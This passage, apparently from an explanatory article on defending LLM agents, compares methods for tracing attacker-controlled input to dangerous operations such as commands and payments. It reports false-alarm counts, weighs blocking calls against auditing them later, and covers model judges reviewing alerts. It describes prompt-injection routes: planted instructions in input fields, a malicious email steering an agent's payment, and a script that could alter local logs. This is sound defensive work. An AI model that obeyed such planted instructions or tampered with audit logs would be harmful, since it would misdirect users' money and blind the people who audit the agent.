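| Nothing | A general instruction leaves no visible trace |

About 85% of inputs left some trace. The model echoed key terms from 41% of inputs, put another 10% into slots in a template, and copied whole phrases or sentences from only 1.6%. A search for names and key terms would therefore find many more of these connections than a search for long exact passages, which would miss most of them.

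To measure false alarms, the researchers examined 62 files that contained a dangerous operation, such as running a command or a database query. Three reviewers judged 353 input-operation pairs and found that an attacker's text could get from the input to the operation in 110 of them.

| Method | False alarms | Real flows missed |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every input affects the output | 243 | 0 |
| Use the survival labels | 204 | 2 |
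| Ask a model to read the code, prompt and output | 28 | 22 |
| Use the labels, then ask a model to check the code | 2 | 14 |

The labels alone removed only 39 of the 243 false alarms, because an input can affect the model's reply without that reply reaching the dangerous operation. The final check removed nearly all the others by examining only the path through the code. Xu and colleagues didn't test that check without the labels, so it's unclear how much the labels contributed to the best result. Together, the labels and the check also missed 13% of the real flows, and a team looking for security holes might not accept that many misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

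The labels also describe how the model treated ordinary inputs. A model that ignores a harmless setting might respond to the same field if an attacker filled it with instructions. The label "nothing survives" is therefore safer to rely on for fields that outsiders can't write to.

### Blocking a call or auditing it later

Agent-Sentry can stop a payment before the money leaves, but its check has to be quick and can use only what has happened so far, and every false alarm interrupts someone's work. NeuroTaint adds nothing to the user's wait because it runs afterwards, taking an average of 0.25 seconds per run. It can use slower comparisons and can connect a document to something the agent did days later. By then the attacker may have the money, but the company can still warn its bank and look for other memories that came from the same email.

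An audit also gives a reviewer time to reject false alarms. Cai and colleagues had other models judge whether the action behind each of NeuroTaint's 203 alerts was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and only eight of the 187 real connections, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini dismissed 61 of the real connections. The models' instructions helped them by saying to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data.

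Tracing an argument to its source requires an intact log. Wang and colleagues' survey describes logging and provenance systems without mentioning any protection against later changes to their records. Malicious code with access to the user's files, like the installation script in Cisco's attack on Claude Code, could alter a log stored on the same computer.

Comparing an account number with text the agent has read is quick enough to do before every payment. Blocking an email because its meaning resembles something the agent has read is much harder to justify. A reply is usually about the same subject as the message it answers, so this rule would block a lot of ordinary correspondence.
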